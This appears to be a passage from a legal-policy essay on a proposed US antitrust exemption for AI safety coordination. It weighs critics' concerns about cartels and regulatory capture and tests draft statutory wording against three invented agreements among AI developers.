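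If the bill passes, a later Congress could widen the exemption by adding a few words to its list of risks. Any risk it added, such as child safety, would also become a reason for joint limits, even if Congress had only warnings in mind.

### Bodies that outlive their reason

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares, approved no new trunk carriers (major long-distance airlines) in 40 years, according to Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The column cites this as an example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

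The Civil Aeronautics Board could approve agreements between airlines and exempt them from antitrust law. In 1971 it let American, TWA and United jointly cut their flights on four long routes because too many seats were empty. After the oil crisis of 1973, the airlines also defended the cuts as a way to save fuel. The cuts stayed in place while the reason for them changed, until the board ended them in 1975. Congress later abolished the board, but the Department of Transportation took over its power to exempt agreements between international airlines and still has it.

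AI companies could create a lasting body. Gündüz cites reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July about a joint organisation for safety standards. He suspects they want an exemption to give legal cover to cooperation already under way. Such an organisation would have staff, a budget and fee-paying members, so it would have reasons to find new work once it had dealt with the danger it was founded to address. If its members set the threshold for releasing a model, he argues, the threshold becomes a barrier to newcomers even if the members sincerely care about safety.

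Exemptions also survive because the companies that benefit have more reason to defend them than any one customer has to oppose them. A former member of the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which reviewed antitrust law for Congress, recalled at a U.S. Department of Justice discussion of exemptions that the commission had concluded in 2007 that consumers generally bear the harm when an exemption relieves companies of competitive pressure. The insurance exemption at issue in *Royal Drug* dates from 1945, and Congress removed most of its protection for health insurers only with a law that took effect in January 2021.

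### What the critics object to

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson made the best-known criticism. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said at an event in Washington, according to Mondaq. A moat is business slang for anything that protects a company from challengers. At Georgetown University on 15 September, according to The Indian Express, he said that when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic.

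The combination worries him more than either request would alone, because an exemption weakens competition among the existing companies and regulation makes it harder for start-ups to take their customers.

An exemption could also widen as regulation grows. Once the law requires companies to meet a safety threshold, those allowed to discuss thresholds can prepare a common position for the regulator. Their discussions then have influence that Congress may not have expected when it exempted them.

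Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". If he is right that the law already permits legitimate safety work, an exemption would make that work more legally certain, but the only conduct it would newly legalize is conduct that antitrust law now forbids. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that existing law can also deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". In a post quoted by Townhall, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

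In "How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier" (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and offer their own way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Daniel Hanley works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The "ruse" charge concerns the companies' motives, which a drafter cannot determine, but the risk that an exemption's coverage will widen is a problem even if the companies are sincere.

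The U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel of 17 November answered a question about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. According to the Chamber, "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One contributor feared that technical change would soon make statutory rules obsolete, and pointed out that agencies can more easily withdraw guidance "that has outlived its utility". Another was open to an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, because "otherwise, we risk a slippery slope". That contributor's concern was that if nobody defines which agreements are allowed, companies and officials may gradually tolerate more of them even without an exemption.

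The requests may already have broadened. In September Dario Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By 7 October Koenig had reported that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies behind the later request may not share Amodei's position, so this is only weak evidence that narrow requests lead to broad ones.

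### How the bill's supporters can answer

The Law Reform Institute article in Just Security, which makes the fullest case for the bill, answers critics who say existing law is enough by noting that agency guidance does not stop private lawsuits. The consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September show that this concern is real. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they subscribe to the companies' chatbots and say a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but call a private agreement a "shortcut". The bill would not have prevented their lawsuit either, but it would have given the companies a defence, which they would have had to prove.

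The Chamber contributor who preferred guidance saw an advantage in being able to withdraw it, but that is a risk for a company planning several years of joint work.

Supporters can answer the charge that the bill shields large developers from competition by pointing out that it imposes no audits or licences and that small developers can use it too. Its sponsors also introduced it seven weeks before Amodei published his essay. Much of the September criticism targeted his proposal for a slowdown, and the Chamber's question concerned agreements to slow or coordinate releases. The critics therefore have a strong case against the bill's clause on delays but a much weaker one against its clause on information.

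In response to concerns about scope creep, supporters can point out that the bill has a closed list of six risks, that companies must prove their own defence, and that coordination beyond good-faith work on a listed risk remains subject to every existing remedy. However, the burden of proof settles doubts about facts, and much of the growth described above comes from doubts about what the words mean. The bill also does not limit how long a group can keep meeting.

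### Drafting against each kind of growth

| How coverage grows | Drafting choice | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Generous reading of vague words | Closed definitions, and a rule that doubtful cases fall outside | Words that are broad but clear |
| Meetings that drift | Barred topics, agendas, minutes and a lawyer in the room | People who intend to collude and do it elsewhere |
| Amendments | New risks apply only to information sharing unless Congress says otherwise | A Congress that is determined to go further |
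| Bodies that outlive their reason | An expiry date, and a regular statement of the remaining danger | Members who can always find a related danger |

Closed definitions make it harder for courts to widen an exemption, but they increase the pressure on Congress to amend it when new dangers appear. That tradeoff is worth accepting for joint delays, because companies that want wider coverage then have to argue for it in public.

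A rule that doubtful cases fall outside the exemption would write *Royal Drug*'s narrow reading of exemptions into the statute, so a later court could not replace it with a "fair reading". The rule should cover only joint limits, because applying it to warnings would discourage them. An engineer who has found a dangerous flaw should not have to wait for a lawyer to resolve every doubt before warning others. The rule should also apply only in civil cases, since courts in criminal cases normally give defendants the benefit of serious doubt about what a statute means.

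Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a model for supervising meetings. When companies develop a voluntary agreement under it, a government official chairs the meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC receive a full transcript. Weekly engineering calls do not need that much supervision. With an agenda, minutes and an antitrust lawyer who could stop the conversation, the Northway and Eastgate calls would probably have ended before the launch dates came up. These measures work best on people who stray into forbidden topics by accident. But in the 1990s, producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, fixed prices while posing as a trade association's working group, with false agendas and minutes. The FBI exposed them because an executive secretly recorded their meetings.

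A drafter could combine these choices in a clause like this:

The proposed Act limits how far its coverage can widen after enactment. If it is doubtful whether section 3(a)(2) covers an agreement, a court in a civil case must treat the agreement as outside the Act. If Congress adds a risk to the Act, the new risk applies only to section 3(a)(1) unless the amending law expressly extends it to section 3(a)(2). Section 3(a)(2) expires four years after the Act takes effect. Competitors that meet regularly under the Act must circulate an agenda before each meeting, have an antitrust lawyer present with authority to stop the discussion, and keep minutes for five years and give them to the Attorney General on request. These requirements do not apply to an urgent warning if the sender makes a written record of it within three days. Participants may not use the meetings to discuss any subject that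 the Act excludes from protection, and a breach removes protection from that discussion but not from the rest of the meeting. A group that meets regularly must also tell the Assistant Attorney General every two years which covered risk it still exists to reduce, or it loses protection for future meetings.

Without the second sentence of subsection (c), both companies would lose their protection for the whole meeting if anyone made one careless remark about prices. Cautious lawyers would then forbid the meetings, and the hospitals would wait longer for repairs.

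Subsection (e) could not bind a later Congress, but it would force the sponsors of an amendment to say openly that they wanted to let companies withhold products for a new reason. The expiry date in subsection (g) applies only to joint limits because the lapses of the 2015 Act show that an expiry date can disrupt information sharing. Companies need to know that they can still warn each other next year, even if Congress is late with a renewal.

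## Testing a draft on three sample agreements

A clause that looks sound by itself can give a strange result, because companies rarely agree on only one thing. A joint delay usually comes with a release date, and a limit on computing power needs some means of enforcement. A drafter can find many of these problems before a court does by applying the draft to invented agreements.

### Five questions in a fixed order

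The choices a drafter has made so far turn into five questions about any agreement:

1. Does the statute name the risk that the companies want to reduce?
2. Does it cover what they have agreed to do?
3. Do they meet its conditions on purpose and necessity, along with any others, such as notice?
4. Does it exclude any term of the agreement?
5. May every party take part?

The questions about risk and activity come first because a company's purpose has to fit both. The exclusions come later because they remove some of what would otherwise be exempt, though a judge may decide a case on them alone. A term that fails any question is judged under ordinary antitrust law and may still be legal.

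A drafter should ask the questions about each term separately. It is unclear whether a court would do so under the 2026 bill, because the bill tests the purpose of "the relevant action", which could mean a single promise or the whole agreement. If it means the whole agreement, the companies could lose their protection for everything else because of one bad term.

### The agreements

All the companies here are invented. They sincerely want to reduce a danger, so the results depend mainly on the wording of the statute.

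In the account exchange, five developers are trying to stop a laboratory directed by the Chinese government from distilling their models. Each week, every developer sends the others a file on suspicious accounts, with payment card details, internet addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts. Each developer decides for itself which accounts to close. In the fourth week, one developer also sends a list of 400 genuine business customers and what each customer spent last month, so that the others will not mistake them for distillers. The others use the list only for that purpose.

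Real campaigns are large enough to make such an exchange worthwhile. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not look unusual.

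The 60-day hold involves three developers whose next models may be able to break into computer networks without human help. They finish the models on 1 March, 15 March and 1 April. Each gives its model to federal testers for 60 days, so the tests end on 30 April, 14 May and 31 May. All three promise to release on 31 May. In their minutes, they say they chose a common date because a distiller could copy whichever model came out first and because nobody wanted to give a rival a head start. In their notice to the Justice Department, they mention the common date but name hacking as the only risk.

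Four developers and a chipmaker sign the compute pact. The developers fear that larger models will improve themselves and escape human control, so they agree that for a year none of them will use more than 10^27 operations to train a model. Two of them had planned larger runs. The chipmaker promises to sell advanced chips only to developers that sign, which cuts off Southfield, the small developer that refuses to join. The four also promise not to hire each other's safety staff during the year. They describe all of these terms in their notice.

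### The drafts

One of the drafts is the 2026 bill as introduced. The second is an information-only statute that follows the 2015 Act but replaces computer threats with the bill's six AI risks:

> (a) Private entities do not violate the antitrust laws if, for a covered artificial intelligence security purpose, they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other to prevent, investigate or mitigate a covered artificial intelligence security risk.
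>
> (b) A threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such a risk.
>
> (c) This Act does not protect price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The third is a broad statute of one sentence:

> An agreement made primarily for AI safety does not violate the antitrust laws.

The broad statute is probably cruder than anything a sponsor would introduce, but AI companies have asked for a broad exemption, as Koenig reported. It addresses only one of the five questions, purpose, and names no particular risks, activities, exclusions or parties.

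| Agreement | 2026 bill | Information-only statute | Broad statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account exchange | Protects the account data; customer list disputed | Protects the account data but not the customer list | Probably protects everything |
| 60-day hold | Protects the 60 days; common date disputed | Protects neither | Probably protects both |
| Compute pact | Protects the cap and probably the refusal to sell chips, but not the hiring promise | Protects nothing | Probably protects everything |

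### Account data and a customer list

The 2026 bill lists distillation by an entity that China directs as a risk, and it covers any information "relating to" that risk. The account data therefore qualifies if each developer proves its purpose and limits how its staff use the information they receive.

The customer list also relates to the risk, because it helps the others tell customers from distillers. Section 3(d)(1) of the U.S. Senate bill excludes "price or cost information" but, unlike the 2015 Act, does not mention customer lists, so the 400 names can qualify.

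Competent lawyers could disagree about the spending figures. The sender's lawyer would say that a monthly total is not a price, but a customer's lawyer would point out that a rival could easily calculate a price from it. Suppose the list shows that a hospital group spent $90,000 in a month, and the group tells a rival's sales team that it used 30 billion tokens that month. The rival can calculate that the group pays $3 per million tokens. If the published price is $5, the rival now knows it has to beat a $2 discount.

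The developers could have avoided this by asking about one suspicious account at a time. The bill has no necessity condition, so the fact that they didn't matters only as evidence of their purpose.

The phrase "the relevant action" could also make the treatment of the account data uncertain. Suppose a court treated four weeks of exchanges as a single action. Five developers sending one file a week would have exchanged 20 files, so the customer list would be one file in 21, or about 5%. The developers would call that insubstantial. Their opponent would answer that the spending of 400 customers matters more to competition than all the other files together.

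Under the information-only statute, subsection (c) explicitly excludes customer lists and prices, so the customer list has no protection, whatever the motive for sharing it. The account data qualifies as information "necessary to describe or identify" the risk. That standard is stricter than "relating to", so a cautious developer would leave out anything the others did not need to recognise the campaign.

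A drafter who copied more of the 2015 pattern could also exclude the account data from the exemption. If the drafter kept the U.S. Code (2024) exception for breaches of consumer terms, the developers' lawyers would argue that a laboratory buying access for its software has accepted business terms, not consumer terms, and that opening accounts under false names is more than a breach of terms. They would have a good argument for those accounts but a weaker one for ordinary chatbot subscriptions in real names. One campaign could use both kinds, so engineers would have to sort the accounts before sharing data about them.

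The broad statute probably protects the customer list as well, because the exchange as a whole was mainly for safety and the statute excludes no terms. An opponent could argue that sharing the list was a separate agreement with a separate purpose, but the sender still meant to prevent mistakes.

### A hold with a common release date

The 2026 bill clearly covers the 60-day delay. It lets developers "enter into agreements" to delay a release, a model that breaks into networks on its own is a strong candidate for an "offensive cyber weapon", and the companies gave notice.

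The common date is harder to defend. The developer that finished on 1 March could release on 30 April if it had to wait only for its own test. Waiting for the common date adds 31 days, about a third of that developer's 91-day wait. It adds 17 days for the developer that finished on 15 March.

One lawyer would argue that those days serve safety, because a hostile laboratory that copied the first model would gain the hacking ability that the notice describes. Another would reply that the notice must detail "the specific" risk, and the companies did not name distillation, which is a separate entry in the bill's list. She would add that preventing a head start is a commercial aim. Whether that aim disqualifies the agreement depends on the dispute described earlier, over whether a court examines the companies' motives or the agreement's terms. Either way, a more specific notice would have helped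 the developers.

A necessity condition would turn this into a dispute about facts. The developers would have to show that copying the first model for a month would have given a hostile laboratory an advantage, and that no milder measure, such as limiting how many questions each new account could ask, would have worked. If they failed, they would lose the extra days but keep the 60.

The information-only statute protects neither promise. The developers would have only a weak argument that the hold is a way of helping each other "prevent" a risk. The antitrust clause in the U.S. Code on which the draft is based covers only information exchanged or assistance provided, and a company that keeps its product off the market provides nothing to its rivals. The developers could tell each other which dangerous abilities the testers had found, but not their release dates, because subsection (c) excludes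 plans for future competition.

Lawyers would then disagree about ordinary antitrust law. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about coordinated releases, it offered them two positions, one of which was that existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. A lawyer who agrees could defend the 60 days as part of a testing programme, though the common date would be hard to describe as narrowly tailored. Another could treat the whole hold as an output restriction, as Holland & Knight warn a court might.

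Under the broad statute, a judge only has to decide whether safety was the main reason for the agreement. The 60 days of testing make it easy to show that it was, which also helps the common date qualify. The developers could have added another month on the same terms.

### A compute cap with a penalty for outsiders

A one-year cap on training fits the bill's words "otherwise limiting" the training of AI. An opponent could object that the cap covers all large models, even those that show no sign of improving themselves. But the bill requires only a "potential" for self-improvement, and the sacrifice by two of the signatories is good evidence of their purpose. A five-year cap would meet the same conditions.

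The refusal to sell to Southfield probably qualifies too, because the bill's ban on boycotts does not cover joint limits. The chipmaker also loses sales to Southfield, which makes its safety motive easier to believe. Southfield's lawyer would argue that denying chips to one company punishes it for not signing and does not reduce any risk, and that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. She might win, but the judge would have to apply the boycott ban to joint limits when the sponsors wrote it for the other clause.

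Her client would be slightly better off under the 2015 Act. According to the section on non-participation printed with the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, nothing in that law makes a company liable for choosing not to take part. The 2026 bill has no such provision. Even if the sponsors added one, it would only protect Southfield from lawsuits, not get it any chips.

The hiring promise fails the question about activity because the bill protects efforts to reduce risk "via delaying or otherwise limiting" AI, and keeping a safety engineer at her current employer does neither. The companies are not lending each other staff, so they cannot call the promise a condition of "assistance" either. The engineers could sue, and a court would very likely apply the per se rule. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California will ban monopsonization,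 the abuse of power as a buyer, from next year. Employers buy labour, so a prosecutor might also try to use that law if the signatories dominated the hiring of safety researchers.

The hiring promise could also cause the developers to lose their protection for the cap. If a court treated the pact as one action and found that holding down pay was more than an insubstantial part of it, they could lose protection for the entire pact.

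The information-only statute protects none of the three terms, because none is an exchange of information or assistance. The broad statute probably protects all of them if a judge accepts that the pact was mainly about safety. Southfield and the engineers would argue that the chip sales and the hiring promise are separate agreements, each with its own main purpose. The developers would argue that they signed a single document with a safety aim. Under the one-sentence draft, the judge would have little besides these arguments on which to base a decision.

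### Small changes that flip a result

| Draft | Change of wording | Result that flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 bill | Add "customer lists" to the exclusions in section 3(d)(1) | The 400 names lose protection |
| 2026 bill | Replace "enter into agreements" with the June draft's "provide or exchange information or assistance" | The 60-day promise becomes doubtful, and only the talks about it are clearly safe |
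| 2026 bill | In section 3(d)(1), change "Subsection (a)(1)" to "Subsection (a)" | The refusal to sell chips to Southfield loses protection |
| Information-only statute | Keep the 2015 Act's exception for consumer terms of service | Data on some distillation accounts loses protection |
| Broad statute | Replace "An agreement" with "A term of an agreement" | The hiring promise probably loses protection, and the common date becomes doubtful |

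The June wording comes from the U.S. House of Representatives draft. The change to "Subsection (a)" extends all the exclusions to joint limits. The compute cap would still be exempt because the exclusions do not mention restrictions on output. An agreement to release only to approved customers might not be exempt, so boycotts need separate wording.

No comparably small change would make the information-only statute protect the 60-day hold. Congress would have to add a whole clause on delays, with its own conditions. The need for a new clause makes the draft harder for lawyers to stretch, but developers would have no protection for a joint delay until Congress amended it.

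Judging each term separately would also give companies less reason to leave out a doubtful term, since including it could not endanger the rest. They would still owe triple damages for that term, which should discourage most of them. A drafter who wants more deterrence could remove protection from the whole agreement when the companies knew that the exemption excluded one of its terms.

### Protecting a cartel or deterring a useful agreement

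A drafter can exempt too much or too little. The broad statute protects agreements that work like a cartel. Under it, Southfield loses its supplier, the engineers lose potential employers, and neither has a good claim in court. The information-only statute risks deterring a useful agreement, because the three developers may release untested models sooner if they cannot rely on each other to wait. The 2026 bill mostly avoids exempting too little, but it exempts too much in Southfield's case.

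Wording that reduces one error usually increases the other. Adding "customer lists" to the bill would protect the 400 businesses, but it might also stop a developer from naming a real customer whose account a distiller had stolen. Removing the ban on boycotts for joint limits would let developers safely agree to supply only vetted customers, but it would also let a chipmaker cut off a rival.

How strict each clause should be depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a useful joint delay is worth $50 million on average, after subtracting what customers lose by waiting, and that a cartel disguised as a delay costs customers $900 million. If *p* is the share of protected delays that are really cartels, the clause on delays does more good than harm only if 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 900*p*, which means *p* must be below about 5%, or one in 19. Now suppose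 that a useful exchange of warnings is also worth $50 million and a misused one costs $20 million. The clause on warnings is then worth having until about 71% of the exchanges are misused. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison shows why the two clauses may need different degrees of caution.

The two errors are also hard to observe. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little cooperation between ordinary staff. An agreement that a lawyer vetoes leaves no court record, so Congress would learn of it only if a company disclosed it, and companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate the number of these vetoes. A protected cartel may be just as hard to find, since notices of joint limits stay confidential.
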